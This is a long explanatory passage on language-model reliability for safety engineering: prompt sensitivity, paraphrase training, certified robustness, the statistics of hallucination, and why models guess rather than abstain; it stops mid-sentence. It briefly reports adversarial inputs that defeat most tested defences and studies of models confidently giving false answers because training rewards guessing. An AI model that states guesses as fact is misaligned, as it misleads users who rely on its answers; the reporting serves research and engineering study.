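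As with rounding, one changed token can then change the rest of the text, and some tests miss this effect. Researchers often give a model the correct answer up to each position and check only its next prediction. Sadrieh explains that this corrects the model after every error, so it can appear consistent even if the texts it writes by itself differ. In Sadrieh's experiments, the gap between the best and worst wordings shrank when the models only had to rank a list of given answers. An engineer whose system will write free text should not rely on a multiple-choice test of robustness.

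### How large the effect is now

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only the separators, capital letters and spacing in prompts, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points. In 2024, researchers at Apple reported in *GSM-Symbolic* that adding one irrelevant clause to a school mathematics problem could lower accuracy by up to 65%. Both studies tested models that are now obsolete.

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The models scored 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity, a task similar to grading incident reports by severity. The researchers varied only the rating scale in the prompt. They converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and divided that range into low, middle and high categories. Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about 0.10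 on average and put about 20% of texts in a different category.

Some of this is unavoidable, because a text that deserves 0.3 has to become 0 or 0.5 on a scale with three whole numbers. But switching between scales with and without negative numbers still moved 20.3% of texts, even though a scale from −5 to +5 has as many points as one from 0 to 10. Toxicity scores were the least stable. On continuous scales centred on zero, the models rated about half of the comments as highly toxic, compared with 12% to 22% on continuous scales without negative numbers. They seem to have read 0 as "not toxic" even though the prompt gave that meaning to the lowest number on the scale. People also react to negative numbers on rating scales, so whether this change "should not matter" is debatable, but an engineer comparing severity ratings from two departments would still want to know about it.

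Jo and colleagues left random sampling on and did not report how many texts change category when the same prompt runs twice, so run-to-run variation may account for part of the 20%. Sadrieh avoided this problem by setting the temperature to zero. Sadrieh trained four models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 11 unfamiliar tasks with 5 to 15 human-written templates each. The gap between the best and worst templates was 34% of the average score for Llama 3.1 8B and 57% for Llama 3.2 1B.

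Even these gaps understate the problem, because averages can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model gets these results:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | right | wrong | 50% |
| Wording B | wrong | right | 50% |

The two wordings look equally good, yet every answer depends on which one the user chose. Sadrieh measures this with

ρ = 1 − G/L

G is the gap between the best and worst wordings' average scores over all questions. L is the average of the gaps between the best and worst wordings on each question. In the table, G is 0 and L is 1, so ρ is 1. Across Sadrieh's models and tasks, ρ averaged 54%, so a developer who compared only each wording's average score would miss more than half of the sensitivity.

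*When Protection Overrides Consequences* compared 262 approved rewordings with the originals and found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models. Individual answers may still have changed, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points, but it also changed some answers from wrong to right.

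### Do larger models and longer reasoning help?

Studies disagree about whether larger models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity fell as models in the same series got larger, while *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) found that larger models were less robust than smaller ones in the same family. The first study also found that sensitivity fell after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour) and when the prompt included a worked example. Mixture-of-experts models were generally more sensitive than others in the same family.

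In Sadrieh's experiments, the 8-billion-parameter models varied much less on individual questions than the small ones. But Sadrieh adjusted every parameter in the small models and only a small set of added parameters in the large ones, so size was not the only difference. The gap between the best and worst templates shrank with size in the Llama models but grew in the Qwen models. An engineer therefore cannot assume from these results that a larger model will be more robust. Rabanser and colleagues likewise saw only modest gains on paraphrased instructions in the newest of 15 models.

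More reasoning makes outputs slightly more consistent. Jo and colleagues ran three open models at their lowest and highest reasoning levels. At the highest level, the share of texts that changed category was 2.6 percentage points lower when they added or removed negative numbers, and 1.1 percentage points lower when they switched between whole numbers and decimals. More reasoning did not reliably lower the share when they changed the number of points, and for one model the share rose from 19.1% to 22.0%. Reasoning models can also be sensitive to the order of the facts. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, reordering the facts lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by 0.17.

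All these studies use rewordings that a normal user might write, but inputs designed to cause a failure do far more damage. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the non-random defences it tested failed on nearly every request when an attacker had full access to the system. An honest user is unlikely to type such an input by accident, but its existence means that a model can pass thousands of ordinary tests and still have severe failures that random testing would almost never find. Even among ordinary rewordings, the worst ones are often hard to predict, according to research described in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*.

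### Training on paraphrases

If training doesn't require a model to treat inputs with the same meaning alike, a possible remedy is to show it each example in several wordings. Sadrieh compared ways of doing this on the same data. Mixing all the wordings at random gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, with gains of 1.4 to 4.1 points over training on a single wording. But it did not reliably make answers to the same question more stable. Adding more wordings did help the two small models, though each addition helped less than the last.

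A consistency loss adds the missing comparison to the objective:

L = L_answers + λ · JS(p, p′)

Here p and p′ are the model's probability distributions for the two wordings. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and λ sets how much the difference counts. This method gave the best results on Llama 3.1 8B. On both Qwen models, it gave the least stable answers of any method and did worse than training on a single wording. Sadrieh found that the models had learned to be consistent on the training tasks but not on new ones. A contrastive method, which pulls the hidden states of equivalent prompts together and pushes others apart, was steadier, but plain training on mixed wordings matched or beat it.

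Sadrieh traced part of the difficulty to the gradients, the parameter adjustments computed from each example. For 57% of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings of the same examples gave adjustments in opposite directions. Sadrieh's remedy is to find the direction with the larger total and average only the adjustments in that direction. If three wordings give +3, +2 and −4, the ordinary average is 0.33. Because their sum is positive (+1), the new method averages only +3 and +2, which gives 2.5.

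On the two small models, the new method roughly halved the variation between wordings on questions the model could answer at least once. It had no such advantage on the larger models, where Sadrieh trained only the added parameters. In a sample of six difficult questions, the method made one model give the same answer to every wording of four questions, but one of those four answers was consistently wrong.

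### Standard inputs and votes

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and remove variation in wording before the input reaches it. Let c be a program that rewrites a message in a standard form. If two messages x and x′ have the same standard form (c(x) = c(x′)), a deterministic model must give them the same answer. The weak point is now c. If c is another language model, it may rewrite two equivalent messages differently, or drop a "not". If c is a form with fixed fields for pressure, valve position and alarm state, the wording can't vary, but the user can only report what the form has fields for.

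Rewriting inputs in a standard form makes a model's answers more consistent, but not necessarily correct. Sadrieh's results suggest that no single wording is best for every question, so the model will answer some questions worse in the standard form than in the user's own words. Standardising the rating scale in the study by Jo and colleagues would have made the scores comparable, but would not have shown whether 15% or 50% of the comments were highly toxic.

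Voting instead uses the variation. The system asks the same question in several wordings and returns the most common answer. If each of five wordings is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But errors are rarely independent, because the same model answers every version. If it lacks a fact or has learned a wrong one, all five answers may be wrong. Voting also takes several times as much computation and leaves the model as sensitive to wording as before.

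### Certified robustness

None of these methods guarantees anything about wordings the developer has not tried. Certified robustness gives a limited guarantee by proving that no change to the input up to a given size can alter a classifier's output.

Randomised smoothing is the most widely applicable method. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common class. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class gets a share of at least p₁ of the votes and the runner-up gets at most p₂. The result then cannot change for any input within the distance

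r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The proof works because a small shift of the input barely changes the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. It applies to the vote, not to the original classifier. It also holds only with high probability, because the shares are estimates from a sample.

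Bound propagation gives an exact guarantee. It replaces each input value with a range and works out the range of every later value. If x lies between 1 and 2, then 3x − 1 lies between 2 and 5. If the lowest possible score of the winning class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no input in the range can change the result. But the ranges tend to grow too wide because the method doesn't track how values are related. For the same x, the true value of x − x is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Cullen and colleagues report that these techniques need too much time and memory to be feasible for complex networks.

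Like determinism, a certificate does not show whether the answer is right. Cullen and colleagues point out that a classifier would be certified at every input if it always returned the same class with 75% of the votes.

*LipNeXt* (2026) extends certification for images to models with billions of parameters by limiting how quickly the output can change with the input. Smoothing can in principle work with any model, but *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that it requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. At one second per answer, 100,000 samples take about 28 hours of computing, although many processors can share the work.

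Certificates for text are much narrower. Researchers can't add a little noise to a word, so they replace or mask tokens at random. Chen and colleagues certified a detector based on GPT-4o that only decides whether a request is harmful. On average, its certificate covered changes to about two tokens. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) gives exact guarantees for character edits, but only for convolutional classifiers, a simpler kind of network than a language model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proved properties of a model the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. At that size, the proof covered only one skill, closing quotation marks, and applied to a component the researchers had built themselves.

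The main obstacle is the lack of a distance between texts that reflects how much their meanings differ, and more computing power would not remove it. A paraphrase usually changes far more than two tokens, so a two-token certificate doesn't cover it. Yet changing two tokens is enough to turn "open above 2.6 bar" into "close below 2.6 bar", so a proof that the answer stays the same under every two-token change would certify a dangerous fault. Smoothing also needs a short list of classes to vote on, which free text doesn't have.

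*BEAVER* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee that does apply to language models. It draws prompts at random from a distribution that the developer specifies, rather than covering every possible rewording. It then computes firm bounds on the risk for each prompt and infers how much of the distribution is risky. In a privacy test with 300 hostile prompts, it established with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the distribution was risky for each of five models. The guarantee covers only prompts from the specified distribution, and operators under pressure may write very different ones.

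## How training produces false statements

A model that gives the same answer on every run and to every wording of a question can still be wrong. OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three wrong answers, even though they told it to answer only if it knew. They also got three wrong answers when they asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation.

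*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical argument to show that pretraining pushes a model towards false statements even if every sentence in its training data is true. Errors in the data, some kinds of later training and the model's own earlier mistakes make the problem worse. Other researchers have proved that no model can avoid hallucination entirely if it must handle an unlimited range of questions or texts, but few safety functions require this.

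### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the task of recognising them, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. A good text predictor gives true statements more probability than false ones, so anyone with access to its probabilities can use them to classify statements as true or false. If this classification is often wrong, the model must also generate false statements, and the theorem quantifies how many.

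Let X be a finite set of plausible texts. Each one belongs either to V, the valid texts, or to E, the errors. A text with a single falsehood belongs to E, while an honest "I don't know" belongs to V. The training text follows a probability distribution p that gives errors no probability at all. The trained model has its own distribution p̂, and its error rate is the chance that a text it writes is in E:

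err = p̂(E)

The Is-It-Valid test starts with a fair coin. On heads, the tester draws a text from the training distribution. On tails, the tester draws one from E, with every error equally likely. To label the text x, the tester looks up the probability p̂(x) that the model gives it. If this is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the label is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". The share of wrong labels is err_iiv. The theorem is

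err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If T is the set of texts with probabilities above the threshold, then

δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

This is the gap between how often the model writes texts from T and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The proof covers the two ways the test can mislabel a text. One is to accept an error as valid. The tester draws each error with probability 1/(2|E|), so accepting one adds that much to err_iiv. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so the same error adds more than twice as much to err.

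Now suppose the test rejects some valid texts, which make up a share q of the training distribution. These rejections add q/2 to err_iiv, because the coin comes up heads half the time. By the definition of δ, the model writes texts from below the threshold with probability at least q − δ. Valid texts contribute at most |V|/|E| to this probability, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least q − δ − |V|/|E|, comes from errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

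### Birthdays

Suppose one person's birthday is missing from the training data and, for now, that the model cannot answer "I don't know". The model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects every date. It is right about the 364 wrong dates and wrong about the correct one, which comes up half the time, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

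For a mixture of famous and obscure people, err_iiv would be lower. If it is 0.10 and δ is 0.02, then

err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − 0.02 ≈ 0.177

so the model gets at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. If "I don't know" counts as a second valid response for each person, the ratio becomes 2/364 and the bound falls to about 17%.

### Why the bound is about base models

A base model has finished pretraining but not post-training. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts, and this keeps δ small. Suppose texts in T make up 40% of the training distribution but the model writes them only 30% of the time. Training could lower the loss by raising all their probabilities by the same small factor. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss under this adjustment, so δ is 0 when no such adjustment lowers the loss. Measurements of GPT-4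 on multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI reproduces, fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

The inequality holds for every model, but it guarantees errors only when δ is small. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. Its δ is close to 1 because the training text rarely contains that sentence, so the inequality allows an error rate of zero.

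Adding "I don't know" to the training data isn't enough to stop a model from inventing facts. Suppose that in the training text, 70% of questions about obscure birthdays are answered with a date and the other 30% with "I don't know". A calibrated model can match these proportions by declining 30% of the time and inventing a date for most of the rest. To be truthful, it would have to decline whenever it lacks the fact, and so depart from the training distribution. Developers can train for this after pretraining, although most benchmarks reward guessing.

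The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no errors and, in the version with prompts, that users ask the same mix of questions as appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The error rate applies to outputs sampled at temperature 1. Greedy decoding changes the output distribution, but if a date is missing from the data, the model's top choice has no more basis in the data than any other date.

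### Facts that appear once

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but no pattern would let it work out one person's birthday from other people's, however many examples it had. Kalai and colleagues represent facts like birthdays by assuming that the right answer to each question is random and independent of the others.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* then treats an answer as if it were drawn after training when the training data contain no information about it. The labels on those questions are therefore wrong half the time on average, whatever the model has learned. So err_iiv is at least about half the share of questions with missing answers, and the factor of 2 in the theorem doubles this lower bound to about the whole share.

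The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the samples in a collection to estimate how much is missing from it. It estimates the chance that the next sample will be new as the share of samples that occur exactly once, because each of these would have been new to anyone who had only the others.

Suppose a training set has ten statements about birthdays: six about Einstein, two about Marie Curie, and one each about two private citizens. Two of the ten are about people mentioned only once, so the chance that the next statement is about someone new is roughly 20%. Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate. With a million, the estimate would be within 0.6 percentage points of the true value with 99% probability, according to the guarantee in the supplement.

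Together, these steps give the best-known result in the paper. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. The full statement, for N training examples and with 99% probability, is

err ≥ s − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If s is 0.2 and δ is 0, the bound is about 19% with a billion training examples and about 8% with a million. The 20% figure is an approximation for very large training sets.

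The errors in this result come from facts the model never saw. The number of once-seen facts only indicates how many unseen facts there are, and the model may have memorised every once-seen fact. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that memorises everything in its data and guesses the rest. Its error rate is barely above the bound when N is large, so a much higher bound cannot be proved from these assumptions.

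The theory fits some everyday experience. Most country capitals appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong. Dates from obituaries and details from town meeting notes often appear only once. A torque value that a manufacturer printed in a single service bulletin would be like the obituary dates, while the conversion from bar to pascals would be more like the capitals. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the link between hallucination, facts that appear only once in training, and calibration.

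Models have often made up citations, which are harder to explain this way. Researchers publicise their papers, so most titles appear many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The theorem gives a minimum error rate but no maximum, so an engineer cannot conclude that a model will be accurate about a subject just because documents about it are widely copied.

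### When the model is the wrong tool

More data doesn't help if the model cannot represent the answer. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model must give "her mind" the same probability after either one. If the two sentences are equally common, and the only correct endings are "her mind" for the first and "his mind" for the second, the model is wrong at least half the time.

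Modern models have a similar difficulty with letters because they receive text as tokens rather than individual letters. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Better models can therefore remove this kind of error, but even they cannot reliably state a birthday that they were not given and cannot look up.

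### Bad data, new facts and snowballing

Real training text contains falsehoods, and the cross-entropy loss rewards a model for predicting a common misconception just as it does for predicting a fact. OpenAI cites three studies in which models repeated errors from their training data. Post-training reduces some of these errors, such as misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It probably helps less with a wrong number in a technical table, because the people who rate answers are unlikely to notice it.

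Text can also become false after it is written. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) lists outdated knowledge among the known causes of hallucination. If a hundred documents contain an old torque value and one contains its replacement, a model that imitates the data will favour the old value. Cleaning such data would require someone to find the sentences that were true when written but no longer are, as well as those that were always false.

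Developers often try to fill gaps in a model's knowledge by fine-tuning it on their own documents. According to OpenAI's summary of work by Gekhman and colleagues, simple fine-tuning on new information can lower hallucination rates at first and then raise them. One plausible explanation is that a model trained to give answers it initially had no basis for may learn a general habit of answering confidently without a basis, as well as the facts themselves. A company that fine-tunes a model on its plant manuals should therefore also test it on questions the manuals do not cover, and should not assume that longer training is safer.

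Errors can also build on each other within a single answer, which researchers call snowballing. As in the valve example, a model can produce one wrong token and then fluently defend it. Pretraining gives the model little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because it only continues text that someone else wrote. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

Even without snowballing, longer answers are more likely to contain a false statement. If each of 20 statements independently has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is 33%.

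### A proof that every model hallucinates

These causes leave open whether a sufficiently good model could avoid hallucination completely. Xu and colleagues argue that it could not. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that always finishes and returns an output. They represent the truth as another computable function, f, which gives the one correct output for every input. In their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one input.

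Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models in rows and the inputs in columns, with each stage of a model's training in its own row. Then go down the diagonal and define the truth as something different from each answer there. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the table might be:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
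|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2 and model 3 on question 3. The same construction works for an infinite list of models. Xu and colleagues also define a version in which the correct answer to question n differs from the answers of models 1 to n. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions.

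This proves that no training method can produce a model that would be right about everything no matter what the truth was, but not that every model is wrong about the actual world, because the truth in the proof is defined from the models' answers so as to contradict them. Xu and colleagues apply the result to the real world by saying that their formal world is part of it. That doesn't establish that a model will fail on the function a particular user needs.

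A system that has to match 500 alarm codes with 500 procedures could use a table with 500 rows, which is a computable function and can get every match right. The theorem still applies to the table, in the sense that the table would be wrong if the procedures were different, but the table only needs to work for the procedures the plant has.

Xu and colleagues' results about specific problems are more relevant to engineers. Listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet means writing 2ⁿ strings, more than a billion when n is 30. A model whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n must therefore fail once n is large enough. For other problems, such as deciding whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, no program can solve every case. If an engineer asks a model whether arbitrary control software can reach an unsafe state, the model, like any other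 program, will sometimes have to abstain or risk being wrong.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem does not cover models with access to outside knowledge such as a database. They still claim, as a direct corollary, that language models without external aids cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically. This doesn't follow for a limited task, because the theorem is about general problem solvers. Advice against using unaided models for such decisions may still be good, but it should be based on measured error rates and the difficulty of proving that those rates are low enough.

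### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but reply that the number of failing inputs matters less than their probability. Suppose users choose whole numbers, picking 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. A program that fails on every number above 20 fails on infinitely many inputs, but users will pick one of them only about once in a million choices.

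They prove that, for any truth and any distribution of questions, a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, provided the training data is free of errors, large enough and drawn from the same distribution as the questions. The method in their proof is rote memorisation. The program stores every short question with its answer and returns an empty text for anything else. This works because, with enough data, almost every question users will ask has already appeared. The proof agrees with the result of Kalai and colleagues, because almost no fact appears only once in such a data set.

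The difficulty is the amount of data required, which grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For example, an alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives about 4 × 10²⁸ possible texts of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about how language works. They intend the theorem as a rebuttal of the diagonal argument, and it is a good one, but it does not provide a practical way to build a truthful model.

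Their conclusion also needs care in safety work. They note that engineers in information theory routinely ignore very unlikely errors, and concede that whether this is acceptable depends on the application. A low average error rate can hide failures in the conditions that matter. If emergencies account for one question in a million, a model could answer every emergency question wrongly and still have an overall error rate of one in a million.

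### Validity against breadth

A third group of theorems concerns whether avoiding errors forces a model to become repetitive. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models text generation as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of valid texts. An adversary secretly picks a language K from a list that the learner knows, and reveals its texts one at a time. After each one, the learner must produce a new text from K, and it gets no feedback. If the learner can check whether any given text belongs to any language on the list, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. This holds even if the list is infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered. The result was surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that learners in this game generally cannot identify K itself.

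The algorithm succeeds by generating cautiously. Suppose the texts are numbers and the adversary reveals 4, 8 and 12. K could be all whole numbers, the even numbers or the multiples of 4. A learner that continues with 16, 20 and 24 is right in all three cases, but if K is all whole numbers, it omits three quarters of them. When the list of candidates for K is infinite, this narrowing may never stop.

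Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that a trade-off of this kind is often unavoidable. They require breadth, so the model must eventually be able to produce every valid text it has not already seen, and no invalid ones. If learners cannot identify the languages on a list in the game above, no model that writes one token at a time can meet this requirement for that list. The proof shows that if such a model existed, someone could check which texts it can produce and use the results to identify K, which Gold and Angluin had shown to be impossible.

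The impossibility disappears if the training data also include examples marked as invalid. Learners can then achieve breadth without errors for every countable list of languages, which Kalavasis and colleagues see as an argument for post-training with human feedback. Learners can also achieve it without such examples when they can identify the languages, as they can for every finite list.

Later work studies partial breadth. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) describe an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that covers at least half of K, measured by density, while making only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary may reveal the other half itself. Panigrahi and colleagues also study learners that may keep making errors forever at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages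 that a learner can handle at that rate but at no lower one. These collections are uncountable, so the earlier guarantee does not cover them. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) still treats the best achievable breadth as the central question.

A safety function rarely needs breadth. A system that reports one of 12 valve states falls outside these theorems, because they assume infinitely many valid texts. For systems that write free text, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that if the designers can list a finite number of possible rule sets, an algorithm can write only valid new texts after seeing a fixed number of distinct examples. If the list is infinite, the errors still stop eventually, but an engineer can't tell whether they have stopped. These guarantees apply to specially designed algorithms, and a neural network trained on the same examples may behave differently.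 In the basic game, a valid text doesn't have to answer a question, so a learner could succeed by writing true sentences about something else.

### Avoiding errors by abstaining

OpenAI counters the claim that hallucination is inevitable with the example of a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers. The program can answer "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. If its database is correct, it never hallucinates. The statistical bound does not imply that it must make errors, because it is not designed to match the distribution of ordinary text. The theorem of Xu and colleagues does apply to it, but only because they allow any computable function to define the correct answers, including one in which 3 + 8 is 12.

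The program avoids errors by answering very few questions. OpenAI also points out that no model will ever reach 100% accuracy, regardless of its size or search ability, because some questions cannot be answered. A truthful model must therefore sometimes decline to answer. An operator who reads "I don't know" on an advisory screen can consult the manual. Inside a control loop, that reply does not stop the machine, so engineers must decide in advance what the machine will do when the model abstains.

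## Why models answer when they do not know

Models often guess when they lack the answer, even though developers could train them after pretraining to say "I don't know". OpenAI argues that models guess because the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing. Other researchers have looked inside models for what determines whether they answer or abstain, and have tried to alter this behavior by changing the reward in training. This teaches models to abstain, but they also withhold many correct answers, and the skill carries over only partly to unfamiliar questions.

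### Guessing pays when mistakes cost nothing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with chance c of being right earns c points on average, so any guess that could be right scores better on average than abstaining. This includes a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

OpenAI checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score this way. In the tenth, WildBench, another language model grades each response from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair response containing false statements. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually applies the same right-or-wrong rule, so it also does not reward abstaining.

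OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong ones.

### Stating the penalty in the question

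Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The average score for answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if c, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. A mistake loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. An answer that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.6 on average under the old rule. At t = 0.9 it scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 on average, so the model should abstain.

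With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 points per 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini would score −51. With a penalty of 9 points, they would score −212 and −651. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0, higher than either model. This rescoring is a little unfair because nobody told the models about the penalty.

In a 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluations, which state the scoring rule in the question. The OpenAI preprint of the work suggests telling the model to answer only above a given confidence, then listing the points for a right answer, a mistake and "I don't know". Some human exams have also worked this way, including India's engineering entrance test and earlier versions of the American SAT.

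Stating the threshold also makes comparisons fairer. If the penalty for mistakes is hidden, a model that guesses more often does best when the penalty is small, and one that abstains more often does best when it is large, so no imperfect model is best overall. If the question states the penalty, the same model can adapt to each one. Testers can then raise t and check whether the model makes fewer mistakes, without asking it for a numerical confidence. OpenAI wants to add such instructions to established benchmarks, because another hallucination test would have little effect while hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

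OpenAI considers it impractical to match the penalty for a wrong answer to the real harm, which depends on the user and the application. This objection is weaker for a safety engineer, who usually has a particular application in mind. If a wrong instruction about a relief valve does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, and abstaining does neither, the confidence threshold for answering should be 0.99.

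### Does scoring explain the guessing?

Models barely respond to being told the penalty for a wrong answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in mathematics, medicine and science. They allowed the models to abstain and stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a mistake. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of questions wrong, even at the highest penalty. With one point for a right answer and a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong loses an average of 9.1 points per question. Newer models may do better, but an engineer shouldn't expect a warning in the prompt to be enough.

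This counts against trying to fix hallucination by rewriting the instructions, but it doesn't refute the incentive explanation, which concerns what developers train models to do. Mohamadi and colleagues also tested that explanation directly by training a small model on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. When training didn't penalize mistakes, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. When training penalized mistakes by 1 to 5 points, it learned to abstain and got fewer than 2% wrong.

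The written reasoning changed too. On one puzzle, the model trained without a penalty wrote "I think I'm stuck" and then gave a wrong answer. It was wrong on 48% of attempts at that puzzle and never abstained, while the model trained with a penalty of 1 was wrong on 8% and abstained on 70%.

The experiment is good evidence that a right-or-wrong reward can produce guessing. It cannot show how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from such a reward, because developers do not publish the rewards they use. The incentive also seems not to be overwhelming, since OpenAI released a model that, by the company's figures, abstained on half of SimpleQA while leaderboards still rewarded guessing. OpenAI also says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

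The explanation also covers only guesses made under uncertainty. If most documents give an outdated torque value, a model may be 95% confident in it, so a 90% confidence threshold would not stop the mistake. The scoring treats a dose that is wrong by 1% the same as one that is wrong by a factor of ten.

### Familiar names that switch off a refusal

Even if training rewards guessing, a model could contain signs that it lacks an answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) looked for such signs in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. It found a group of features, active by default, that lead the model to decline a question. When the question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress the refusal and the model answers.

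The researchers tested this by artificially activating the known-entity features. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model normally answered that it didn't know the name. With the features activated, it answered that he plays chess.

This suggests how some hallucinations arise without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model recognised his name and gave a famous paper by other people. A familiar name can switch off the refusal even if the model doesn't have the fact requested. A model could fail in the same way when asked about an obscure setting on a widely used pump. The study shows that this mechanism exists, but it traced only a few such prompts in one model, so it can't establish how many hallucinations the mechanism causes.

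### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer or abstain in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions, some answerable and some not. The unanswerable ones had no definite answer, came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or required a document that the researchers had removed.

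For each question, they looked at the logits for the first token of the response and computed a margin:

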